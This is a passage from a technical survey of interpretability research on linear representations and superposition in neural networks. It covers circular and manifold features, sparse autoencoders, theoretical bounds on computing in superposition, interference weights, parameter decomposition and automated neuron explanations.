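One could restore additivity in the last row by counting x₁x₂ as a third feature with its own direction. The main difficulty in testing the hypothesis is deciding whether adding features this way is legitimate.

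*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which networks encode some concepts linearly, from a strong version, on which they encode all concepts that way. Neither version implies that people can understand the features. In the comments on the LessWrong essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, its author treats interpretability as a separate assumption, since every feature could be interpretable in a format more complicated than a linear one.

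### What the 2022 paper left out, and Olah's correction

Elhage and colleagues included both additivity and one-dimensionality in their definition of a linear representation. For features with more dimensions, they referred readers to an appendix called "What about Multidimensional Features?". Two years later, Chris Olah admitted that the team had never published it.

The paper does have an appendix on non-linear compression, which covers the trick of storing two numbers in one by using different decimal places. For two numbers x and y between 0 and 1, the general formula is

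t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z,

where ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down to a whole number. With Z = 10 this is the decimal scheme. A network cannot compute the sudden jumps in this function, but it can replace them with steep slopes. Elhage and colleagues calculate that even with Z = 3 and slopes 0.1 wide, the scheme reconstructs the two numbers better than keeping one of them or their average.

They had two other reasons to doubt that networks use such codes widely, besides the difficulty of reading them with weighted sums. Training might have trouble finding matching compression and decompression steps. The scheme also needs many neurons, about 36 in their example, before it beats linear compression. They describe their view that superposition scales better in large models as "just intuition".

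Olah separated the two halves of the definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), after work on circular features had convinced him that the earlier wording was confusing. He now calls a representation linear if features combine by addition and a feature becomes more intense by scaling, meaning that its contribution gets longer without changing direction. A feature may occupy several dimensions as long as it meets both conditions. For a day of the week, the angle on the circle would then indicate which day it is, and the distance from the centre would indicate how strongly the day is present.

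Olah considers the adding and scaling of features much more fundamental than their one-dimensionality, because most interpretability research could carry on with small changes if some features had several dimensions. If features did not add and scale, researchers would have to start over, since they would no longer know how to interpret the weights.

This revision drops a claim that the evidence contradicted, and it is consistent with most of the earlier evidence, which came from linear probes and from adding vectors to activations. Both methods work with one fixed meaning at a time, and on a circle of days, a single meaning such as "Tuesday" still has a direction, which Olah calls a ray. However, a circle has infinitely many rays, and none of them is special. If every ray counts as a feature, a single circle in a plane has more features than dimensions, and superposition becomes trivial.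 The revised hypothesis therefore needs a different way of counting features.

### The Othello test

The best-known test of the linear hypothesis, which used a transformer trained on Othello, came before this revision. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the toy model paper, and his colleagues trained the transformer on games made up of random legal moves. They found that they could recover the board from its activations with a non-linear probe but not with a linear one.

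They also checked whether the transformer used this information by altering its residual stream step by step until the non-linear probe indicated a different board. The transformer then produced moves that were legal on the new board, even when no legal game could reach that board. It therefore seemed to compute the state of every square and rely on it, so the failure of the linear probes looked like significant evidence against the hypothesis.

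Olah replied that the transformer might represent different features linearly. Neel Nanda, whose comment appears with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, had independently come to the same view and found that the transformer represents Othello pieces as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white.

Algebra shows why the first probes failed. Let m be 1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The piece is black exactly when the product m·s is 1. If the activations represent m and s along separate directions, a linear probe can compute only a weighted sum of them. When all four combinations are equally common, no weighted sum correlates with the product, so the probe does no better than guessing. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product. A linear probe trained only on black's turns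 would also succeed, because s would be constant.

Nanda regards the episode as a success for the hypothesis, which "faced genuine risk of falsification". The prediction came before the result and went against the evidence at the time. But Olah had not said which features would turn out to be linear, so if Nanda had found none, a defender could have replied that nobody had tried the right ones yet.

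Elhage and colleagues accept that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. Without some limit on this choice, the hypothesis cannot fail. For example, one could give every possible Othello board its own feature and direction. Exactly one feature would be active at a time, so any encoding would count as linear.

Nanda's description uses the same number of features as the black-and-white description, which is well within any sensible limit, and it suits a transformer that plays both sides. His edits along these directions also changed the transformer's moves, though he calls this evidence circumstantial. The result therefore supports the claim, which could have been false, that the board has a linear description about as short as the obvious one. The test would have been stricter if Olah had stated beforehand how many features the alternative description could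 use. For other researchers, a failed linear probe is a reason to doubt the chosen feature before doubting linearity.

### Circular days and months

Olah changed his definition because of evidence in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). To show that a feature is two-dimensional, one must rule out that it is just a pair of one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts, and dog breeds an example of parts that never occur together.

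A point that can lie anywhere on a circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other, with each limiting the values the other can take, and both are usually non-zero. Real activations never satisfy such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to being reducible in either way.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" used sparse autoencoders to search for irreducible features. It grouped latents with similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and examined the shape of the resulting points. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had circles for days and months. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined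 score for irreducibility.

The circles could still be a by-product that the models never use. In the toy networks of Prieto and colleagues, correlations between words were enough to arrange the months in a circle. Engels and colleagues therefore tested the models on small calculations such as "Two days from Monday is", with 49 combinations for days and 144 for months.

| Model | Correct on days | Correct on months |
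|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

In the two larger models, they found the plane of the circle, moved the point for Monday to the position of another day, and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector with one from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the results suggest that the angle encodes the day, as Olah's rule about scaling requires.

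GPT-2 also has the circles, but its answers are about as accurate as guesses. Finding a circle in a model therefore does not by itself show that the model calculates with it.

Because days are discrete, one could still describe the circle as seven separate features that happen to lie in a plane. Olah suggested that it would be more natural to call the circle one continuous feature if midnight on Tuesday lay between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early phrase lay closer to Sunday and the late phrase closer to Tuesday.

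This is good evidence that a few concepts are not represented in one dimension, but it is much less clear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few others that they could interpret. They do not know whether this is because few exist, because their grouping method misses them, or because most have more than two dimensions.

### A curve for counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed example. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of limited width, although the model sees only tokens and no layout. The researchers broke ordinary prose into lines at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability.

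Gurnee and colleagues averaged a model's activations for each number of characters so far in the line, from 1 to 150. The averages lay on a curve that twists through about six dimensions. A linear probe can still read the count with an R² of 0.985, so reading a feature accurately with a linear probe does not show that the model stores it along one direction.

Interventions confirmed that the model uses this curve. Removing the six-dimensional space that contains it greatly increased the loss on line breaks but barely affected other predictions. Replacing the average vector for the true count with the average vector for a different count changed whether the model started a new line.

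Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one dimension would not be enough. Placing 150 counts on a straight line would require either very long vectors or gaps between neighbouring counts so small that noise would hide them. A curve can keep neighbouring counts distinguishable using vectors of similar length. The model also has to compare the count with the line width of the text, which it does partly by rotating one curve to line up with another, and rotation is impossible in a single dimension.

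The six dimensions are also far fewer than the 150 needed to give each count a perpendicular direction, so the curve has ripples. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, counts somewhat further apart have vectors pointing partly in opposite directions, and beyond that the similarity becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues identify these ripples with interference. They reproduced the pattern in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels the rest. The simulation resembles the repelling electrons used to explain the toy model's pentagons, except that here the overlap between neighbours is useful because it reflects how close the counts are.

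### Codes that depend on size

Additivity still holds for the circle and the curve. Csordás and colleagues found a case where linearity fails more thoroughly, in small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time, updating a single list of numbers called its state. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. Their states had between 48 and 1,024 dimensions, and all the networks repeated at least 95% of the sequences correctly.

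The obvious linear solution is to keep a separate group of dimensions for each position in the sequence. Csordás and colleagues tested for this by rotating the state and searching for such groups. They then swapped the contents of some groups with those from another sequence and checked whether the network repeated the expected mixture of the two sequences. They also tested whether the groups store pairs of neighbouring tokens.

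Neither worked in the smallest networks. The researchers then noticed that the gates controlling how much of each new token enters the state closed gradually as the sequence went on. This suggested that every position uses the same directions at a different scale. They called these codes onion representations, because one has to peel off the larger contributions to reach the smaller ones.

For a simplified example, let token A be (1, 0) and token B be (0, 1), and let the scales for three positions be 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A gives

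(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

The first entry of (1.01, 0.1) is the largest, so the first token is A. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1), so the second token is B. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), so the third is A. A linear probe cannot decode the sequence this way. If A and B are equally likely at every position, the best linear readout of the second token has an R² of about 0.01, because the first token's contribution to the vector is ten times as large.

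To test the idea on the trained networks, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position. To replace one token with another at a given position, they added the difference between the two tokens' vectors, multiplied by that position's scale. The table shows how often each kind of edit produced the intended output.

| Dimensions | Separate positions | Pairs of tokens | Scales |
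|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

This result refutes the strong version of the hypothesis as a claim about all networks. It also weakens the 2022 argument that training would struggle to find matching compression and decompression steps, since these networks found them without help. But the purely scale-based solution appeared only in small networks, and the larger ones had linear representations. The result doesn't show that large transformers use such codes for anything important.

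The example partly fits superposition, because the contributions of different positions still add, at least well enough for the edits to work. But it breaks Olah's second rule, since a shorter vector means a later position, not a weaker feature. One could restore one-dimensional features by treating "A in first place" and "A in second place" as separate features that share a direction. Elhage and colleagues anticipated this when they wrote that non-linear codes can be seen as linear ones with more exotic features. As in Othello, one can keep the hypothesis if one may choose the features freely, but knowing the directions would not be enough to read features that share one.

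### What a sparse autoencoder does to a circle

A sparse autoencoder can represent only directions, so it has to approximate a curve with many of them. On a circle of radius 1 where every angle is equally likely, two perpendicular latents cannot reconstruct every point, because their activations cannot be negative. Four latents along the two axes and their opposites can, usually with two active at a time. Adding more latents still lowers the sparsity penalty, as the following calculation shows for latents spread evenly around the circle.

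| Latents on the circle | Average squared error if one is active at a time | Average total activation if two neighbours reconstruct the point exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 1.01 |
| 32 | 0.003 | 1.00 |

These are the best possible values, which a trained SAE would only approximate. They improve with every added latent, so there is no natural stopping point. Each latent covers a short arc of the circle. A researcher who looked at only one latent would find that it represents "roughly Tuesday" and would see no sign of the circle.

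A latent may also split in larger dictionaries because it covers a range of a continuous quantity. One can divide that range as finely as one likes, even though it contains no smaller features.

It also creates a scaling problem, which Michaud and colleagues raised in 2025. With N latents and one active at a time, the error on the circle is about 3.3/N², so adding a latent reduces it by about 6.6/N³. Suppose the circle is present on 1% of tokens, and a separate feature of the same size is present on one token in a million. Leaving out the rare feature adds one millionth to the average error. Until about 40 latents cover the circle, adding another there reduces the average error by more than representing the rare feature would. If the rare feature occurs only once in 100 million tokens, the number rises to about 190.

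The problem is worse for a surface than for a curve, because it takes many more tiles to cover an area than a line. The number of latents a surface absorbs grows with the square root of how much more common it is than the rare feature, whereas for a curve it grows with the cube root. If a model has many common, high-dimensional features, a larger SAE could therefore use most of its new latents to tile those features more finely and find few new ones. Size alone would then not explain why even very large dictionaries miss many rare features.

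The one well-studied case is reassuring. Gurnee and colleagues found just ten latents for the character count in a dictionary of ten million. Usually two were active at a time, and combining two or three neighbours closely reconstructed all 150 average vectors. Similar latents appeared in dictionaries of other sizes, though some split according to line width. However, a single curve is weak evidence about features with more dimensions.

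Dividing a curve among even a modest number of latents makes explanations harder, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax." The comparison between character count and line width is one rotation in geometric terms, but describing it through latents takes a long list of interactions between pairs of them. Gurnee and colleagues still want to keep the latents, which led them to the curve. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on other models, compares position latents with their automatically written descriptions and finds that the descriptions can fail.

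### Repairs to the concept

Engels and colleagues make the smallest change to the 2022 concept. In their version of the superposition hypothesis, each feature i has a short list of values f_i and a matrix V_i instead of a single direction, and the sum V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … is the activation vector. The features must be sparse and irreducible, there must be many more of them than dimensions, and the subspaces of different features must be almost perpendicular. If every feature is one-dimensional, this is essentially the original hypothesis, so interference and sparsity play the same roles in both versions.

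Defining superposition as having more features than dimensions can miss cases where features are not single directions. Suppose a layer with 150 dimensions contains 100 circles, each spanning two dimensions. The layer has fewer features than dimensions, but the circles would need 200 dimensions to avoid overlapping, so it has the same shortage that superposition was meant to describe. Adding up the dimensions that the features require would capture this case without counting each circle's infinitely many rays as separate features.

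Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, allows contributions of any shape. A concept is a space of possible values, such as a line for time or a plane for locations, and the network represents concepts z₁ to z_k in superposition if

x = φ₁(z₁) + … + φ_k(z_k) + η(ξ).

Each φ maps a concept's value to a vector, and η(ξ) stands for everything else the activations represent. If φ is continuous, the vectors for one concept form a representation manifold, which may curve through more dimensions than the concept has.

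Modell's definition keeps additivity but drops the 2022 requirement that there be more features than dimensions. Two concepts in perpendicular subspaces would count as being in superposition even if the space had many unused dimensions. The word now describes how representations combine. Carnap would allow this change to serve a new purpose, but a result about superposition in Modell's sense is not evidence that a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

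Modell's probe is meant to find the shape of a given concept. An ordinary linear probe looks for a direction that predicts, say, the year. Modell's probe also learns which functions of the year are easiest to predict from the activations. It then finds a direction for each function and combines these directions into a curve. He applied it to Llama 2 7B, using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books and the locations of 17,381 places in the United States. Some of the learned functions were easier to predict than the dates and coordinates. After a rotation that made the functions easier to read, some roughly separated the decades and others picked out individual states.

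Modell could also influence the release year the model gave for a work by adding vectors that follow the curve for time. The probe therefore finds something the model uses. But it needs a concept somebody has already named and labelled, so it can't find unknown features. The underlying theory also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activations, which is doubtful for release dates, since styles and subjects change over the years.

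Engels and colleagues group the latents of an SAE without needing labels. They keep the original directions and treat each group of them as a unit. Their simpler procedure links any two latents whose cosine similarity is above a threshold, then groups all latents connected by a chain of links, so latents on opposite sides of a circle can end up in the same group. This works only if neighbouring latents are close enough together. With a threshold of 0.5, seven latents evenly spaced around a circle would form one group, because neighbours have a similarity of 0.62, while four would each form their own group. The method may also join separate features that often occur together, since these can have similar directions. Gurnee and colleagues would like to see dictionary learning extended to find geometric structures directly.

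Some researchers want to give up additivity as a general assumption. Csordás and colleagues point out that researchers could in principle apply any reversible function to the activations before looking for features, and their edits with learned scales are an example of looking beyond linear subspaces. Engels and colleagues mention a proposal by Black and colleagues (2022), who divide a network's input space into regions called polytopes and use them to judge where a linear description might be valid.

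Methods that do not assume additivity can find codes that every linear method misses, but the 2022 concept of superposition depends on additivity. Interference is the overlap between contributions to a sum, so it has no clear meaning if there is no sum. Comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions also becomes less meaningful, because a single number with enough decimal places can store any number of values. And if the reversible function may be arbitrarily complicated, it could compute a property that the network never computed. A researcher would have to limit the functions in advance, just as the Othello test needed a limit on the choice of features.

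## Computing with features in superposition

The 2022 storage model has a separate output unit for every feature, so a bias and a ReLU can remove the interference from each reading. A layer inside a real network has fewer neurons than features, so each neuron acts on a mixture of features and passes its result to another layer that also has fewer neurons than features. In that next layer, a false signal is indistinguishable from a weak real one, so errors can build up. If each of ten layers passed on the error it received and added 0.1 of its own, the total would equal the signal from a feature active at strength 1. An account of how features fit into a layer therefore doesn't yet explain how a network computes with them.

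### Absolute values on too few neurons

Elhage and colleagues made a first attempt at this problem by training networks to compute the absolute value of every feature. A ReLU network can do this with two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x = −0.7, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second 0.7.

Each feature is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. The network computes h = ReLU(W₁x) and then y = ReLU(W₂h + b), and learns W₁ and W₂ separately. With three features and six neurons, the trained network used one neuron for each feature's positive values and another for its negative values.

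In a second experiment, the networks had 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 absolute values in the clean scheme. Feature i had an importance of 0.8 to the power i. When features were dense, each neuron represented a single feature. As features became sparser, neurons became polysemantic and the network represented more features than it had neurons, though the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic.

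This shows that training can find ways to compute in superposition, but not how well they work. The 40th feature counts only about 1/6,000 as much as the first in the loss, so computing it badly adds little to the total. Comparing losses at different densities doesn't measure the benefit either, because changing the density changes the task.

Elhage and colleagues then examined the weights of a network with only a little superposition. Most of its neurons computed absolute values in the clean way, but two pairs followed a pattern they call asymmetric superposition. One neuron in the pair computes with two features using unequal weights, for example input weights of 2 and −1/2 and output weights of 1/2 and 2. With these weights, its activation is ReLU(2x₁ − x₂/2), and it adds half of this to the first output and twice this to the second. It gives the right value for a positive x₁ or a negative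 x₂, but it also disturbs the other output. The second neuron reduces the error by inhibiting the second output when x₁ is positive, and in the table it subtracts 5x₁.

| x₁ and x₂ | Correct outputs | Equal weights: (1, −1) in, (1, 1) out | Unequal weights | Unequal weights with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 0 |
| 0 and −1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 1 | 0.25 and 1 |
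| 1 and −1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 1.25 and 5 | 1.25 and 0 |

The unequal weights make the first feature interfere strongly with the second output, while the second feature barely affects the first output. Inhibition then turns the large positive error in the second output into a negative one, which the output ReLU removes. The second output is still wrong when both features are active, but this seldom happens if they are rare. The arrangement saves neurons only if the inhibiting neuron also does other work, since two neurons could compute the two halves without interference.

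### Many ANDs from few neurons

The absolute-value network is one trained example, so we can infer little from its size about how much a layer could compute. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied this question mathematically, using features that are either on (1) or off (0). Their basic task, the universal AND, is to determine whether both features are on for every pair among m features. One neuron can do this for one pair, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only if both features are on. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons.

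The construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so the neuron fires when at least two features in its subset are on. To check whether both features in a particular pair are on, one averages the activations of all neurons connected to both.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each has a 5% chance of connecting to any given feature. On average, 25 neurons then connect to both features in a given pair. If both features are on and no others are, all 25 output 1, so their average is 1. If only one of the two is on, along with a third feature, each of the 25 fires only if it also connects to the third. About 5% of them do, so the false signal is about 0.05. Some combinations of features share more neurons by chance, so guaranteeing a small error on every input requires a wider layer.

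Hänni and colleagues prove that the necessary width grows only as a power of log m when the number of active features and the error tolerance ε are fixed. However, the proof is about very large m. The proof sketch sets the width proportional to log⁸m/ε². If the constant of proportionality were 1 and ε were 0.1, the width would exceed the number of feature pairs until m reached about 400,000.

If the input features are themselves in superposition, a width of roughly √m is enough for one layer. To chain many layers, Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers that reduce the accumulated error. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network of width d can then emulate a circuit with d^1.5 features per layer, as long as only a few are active at each stage.

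The proofs require a linear readout to come within ε of the correct value on every input. Linearly separating inputs with a feature from those without it would not be enough, because the gap between the two groups could be too small for the next layer to compute with.

They also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights contains every pairwise AND in this sense, and they take this as evidence that trained networks could use similar solutions. But as with SAEs on untrained networks, recovering "A and B" from a trained layer doesn't show that the network learned to compute it.

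### Limits on capacity

The universal AND is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to encode which pairs matter. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) consider networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of m′ ANDs, with inputs, neurons and outputs all in superposition. They prove a lower bound with a counting argument. Each list needs different weights, so the weights must contain enough information to identify the list.

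For example, 2,000 features form about two million pairs, and specifying one pair takes about 21 bits. A list of 100,000 pairs therefore takes about 2.1 million bits. If one square matrix of 8-bit weights stores the whole list, it needs about 511 rows and columns, so the layer needs about 511 neurons. In general, the number of neurons needed to compute m′ features must grow at least as fast as √(m′ log m′), so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The bound holds for any activation function and for networks that are allowed some errors.

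Storing m′ features can take as few as log m′ neurons if only a few are active at once, so computing with them takes exponentially more neurons than storing them. The bound still lets the number of features grow almost fourfold when the width doubles, whereas in the storage model it could at most double. This is because the storage model assumed that more features meant more active features, while Adler and Shavit keep the number of active features fixed.

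Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to their bound, using on the order of √m′·log m′ neurons. When each input feature affects only a few outputs, the construction sends the inputs to overlapping groups of neurons that serve particular outputs. They report that later work found this technique in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

The two constructions have different capacities, about d^1.5 features for Hänni and colleagues and about d² for Adler and Shavit, ignoring logarithms. Borobia and colleagues attribute the difference to what passes between layers. Hänni and colleagues pass on approximate values. Each computing layer leaves an error of about 1/√d, and the correction layer tolerates an error of at most about d^(1/4)/√F, where F is the number of features. The error stays within this limit only if F ≤ d^1.5. Adler and Shavit instead use thresholds to restore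 exact zeros and ones after each stage, so no error carries over.

The results therefore don't contradict each other, and Borobia and colleagues stress that d^1.5 is only what one particular design can guarantee. The logarithms also matter at realistic sizes. For a width of 10,000, d^1.5 is one million and d² is 100 million, but Adler and Shavit's construction requires dividing d² by the square of the natural logarithm of 10,000, which leaves only about 1.2 million.

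Capacity also depends on what counts as success. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study how wide a layer must be for a separate threshold unit to read each pairwise AND from the same stored features. If k of m features are active, k grows much more slowly than m, and the feature directions are random, the width must be about 16k log m for the expected number of errors to vanish, but only 8k log m for the probability of any error to vanish. Because the units share the same readings, errors are rare but occur in large groups, which makes the second requirement weaker. Both widths assume a threshold halfway between the scores for one and two active features. The best threshold reduces them to 4k log m and 2k log m.

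### Do trained networks compute this way?

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may produce different ones. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained networks on the universal AND with far fewer neurons than input pairs, and found dense circuits in which every neuron contributes to every output. The construction by Hänni and colleagues instead uses random subsets of neurons.

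A network can also appear to compute in superposition when it does not. Braun and colleagues trained a network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, because its loss was lower than computing only 50 of them would explain. Bhagat and colleagues argued in 2025 that this was probably not computation in superposition. The set-up accidentally mixed the inputs, and the network's advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. Li and colleagues cite Bhagat and colleagues for the distinction between "compressed computation" and computation in superposition.

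Borobia and colleagues trained networks on the same 100 functions without the mixing. When they minimised the squared error, the directions of some features became so short that at least one feature had no reliable linear readout, even when only one feature was active at a time. When they minimised the fourth power of the error, a linear readout could detect every feature with up to four active, compared with up to three for random directions without training.

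A plausible reason is that squared error only lightly penalizes neglecting some features. One error of 1 adds ten times as much to the loss as ten errors of 0.1 combined under squared error, but 1,000 times as much under the fourth power. A shortage of neurons and a low loss therefore don't by themselves show that a network computes in superposition. One also has to check whether it computes more functions than it has neurons, and how accurately.

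### Interference weights

Even if researchers knew all the features in two neighbouring layers, they would still need to work out how the first set affects the second. They can calculate a "virtual" weight between any two features by following the path through the network's real weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains that when overlapping directions connect two layers, many of these virtual weights exist only because of the overlap. Because of these "interference weights", the virtual weights do not give a clean circuit diagram.

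The storage model provides the simplest case if one treats its output as a second layer that should copy the first. With two features in one dimension and W = (1, −1), the virtual weights WᵀW are

| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To feature 1 | 1 | −1 |
| To feature 2 | −1 | 1 |

The task does not require either feature to suppress the other, and a network with two dimensions would have zeros where this table, read as a circuit diagram, shows suppression. In their first trained example, Olah and colleagues put 100 features into 20 dimensions. This gives 10,000 virtual weights, but copying the features requires only 100.

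Interference weights can be as large as real ones, so discarding small weights does not reliably remove them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the weights from the base64 latent to the model's outputs included real and apparently spurious ones of similar size, and Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in a more complex toy model. They offer two more principled definitions of interference weights, one based on comparing each weight with the weight the network would have if it had room for every feature, and the other on whether removing the weight raises the loss.

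Both tests require too much computation for large models, since two layers with ten million features each have 100 trillion possible connections between them. In the toy models, measures that need less computation, such as a weight's average effect, recovered much of the benefit of the real weights but were worse at finding all of them.

This problem was a major reason Anthropic turned to attribution graphs, which show how latents influence one another and the output on a single prompt. An inactive latent sends no signal, so most interference weights drop out. If 300 latents are active in each of two layers, only 90,000 connections remain. But a graph that explains one answer can't show that a certain kind of feature never takes part in a computation. Such claims require weights that apply across all inputs, and Olah and colleagues think interference weights may be the fundamental obstacle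 to this kind of analysis.

The note tentatively suggests that research on a model's intentions can mostly ignore interference weights because they do nothing to reduce the loss, but it says this claim needs serious scrutiny. Interference weights still affect the model's behaviour, and may be one reason tiny changes to an input can mislead it. The note is informal and presents its results as preliminary.

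### Decomposing parameters instead of activations

Some researchers conclude that activations are the wrong place to look for a network's basic units. An SAE doesn't show how the weights produced the activations, and a transcoder replaces the layer with a different function. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this substitution makes it hard to relate the description to the actual weights, change the model's behaviour by editing them, or predict what the model will do on unfamiliar inputs. Templeton and colleagues had conceded that they had no rigorous way to test whether their latents faithfully capture the model's computations.

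*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises the argument that the weights are a natural place to look for mechanisms because training changes them directly. Earlier researchers applied standard matrix methods, such as singular value decomposition, to the weights. Singular value decomposition produces perpendicular directions, and no more of them than the matrix has dimensions, so it cannot separate a larger number of overlapping mechanisms.

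Braun and colleagues proposed a method without this restriction, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It splits the weights into components that add up to the original network. The components should be simple, and only a few should be necessary on any given input. The method required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey made it more practical by using smaller components and training a function to predict which ones are necessary on each input.

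Each piece is a matrix of the form UVᵀ, where U and V are vectors. It adds a multiple of U to the output, in proportion to how strongly the incoming activations point along V. If the activations are perpendicular to V, the piece adds nothing, so removing it doesn't change the output. There may be more pieces than the original matrix has rows or columns, so different pieces can act on features in superposition.

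Removing any combination of unnecessary pieces must change nothing. Otherwise, one could write a weight of 2 as 2 + 5 − 5 and remove the 5 and the −5 together without effect, although neither corresponds to anything the network does. Testing the removal of the 5 alone rules this out, because the weight becomes −3. The 2025 method tests random combinations, including partial removals. Its 2026 successor searches for the combinations whose removal does the most damage.

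These methods have recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some that operate on features in superposition. In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They found the pieces about as interpretable as transcoder latents and less prone to splitting. The method also works on attention layers, which move information between positions in the text through parallel units called heads. Some pieces had a recognisable role but spanned several heads, so studying one head at a time would have revealed only part of the mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the pieces by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

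The evidence is still limited. The model has about a hundredth as many parameters as the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the method's developers made the comparison with transcoders themselves. They also rarely needed to group the pieces into larger components, so most of their analysis concerns pieces of single matrices rather than complete mechanisms spanning several layers.

Olah and colleagues question the assumption that a network's weights are the sum of separate mechanisms. Suppose a network has to double two features that it stores in opposite directions along one dimension, as x₁ − x₂. A single weight of 2 gives 2x₁ − 2x₂, so it doubles both. If each feature had its own mechanism with a weight of 2, the sum would be 4. We can still call the shared weight a single component that doubles both features. But when directions overlap only partly, the features share some of their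 weights and need different values for others. Olah and colleagues think a sum of components is a less natural description of that case.

Bushnaq and colleagues avoid strong assumptions about what a mechanism is. They consider components that meet all their conditions good candidates for a network's true mechanisms, if one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

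## What the case says about clarifying concepts and collecting data

People who decompose activations and people who decompose weights still disagree about what a network's basic units are. The history of superposition seems to suggest how to settle such disagreements. For years, researchers had described neurons one at a time without learning why some of them respond to unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues then trained tiny networks and explained the mixing as the result of networks representing more sparse features than they have dimensions. Within three months, others were using dictionary learning to search for the hidden directions. On this account, the field lacked an idea, and describing more neurons would not have supplied it.

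One team did collect the further descriptions, for every neuron in a language model, so we can compare.

### A label for every neuron

Eight months after the toy model appeared, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Cunningham and colleagues later applied the same method to SAE latents.

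OpenAI concedes in its summary of the same title that the vast majority of the 307,200 explanations scored poorly. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that scores fell in later layers and fell steeply when the method was tried on larger models.

This is roughly what we would expect if most neurons help represent many unrelated features, because no short description would then fit. Bills and colleagues also tried explaining directions. They started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched GPT-4's predictions, and repeated the cycle. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. However, the comparison favours the directions, because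 the procedure optimised them for this score but did not optimise the neurons.

Even the highest-scoring explanations were unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron fired on only 64% of the test phrases its explanation covered, and half of the phrases it fired on fell outside the explanation.

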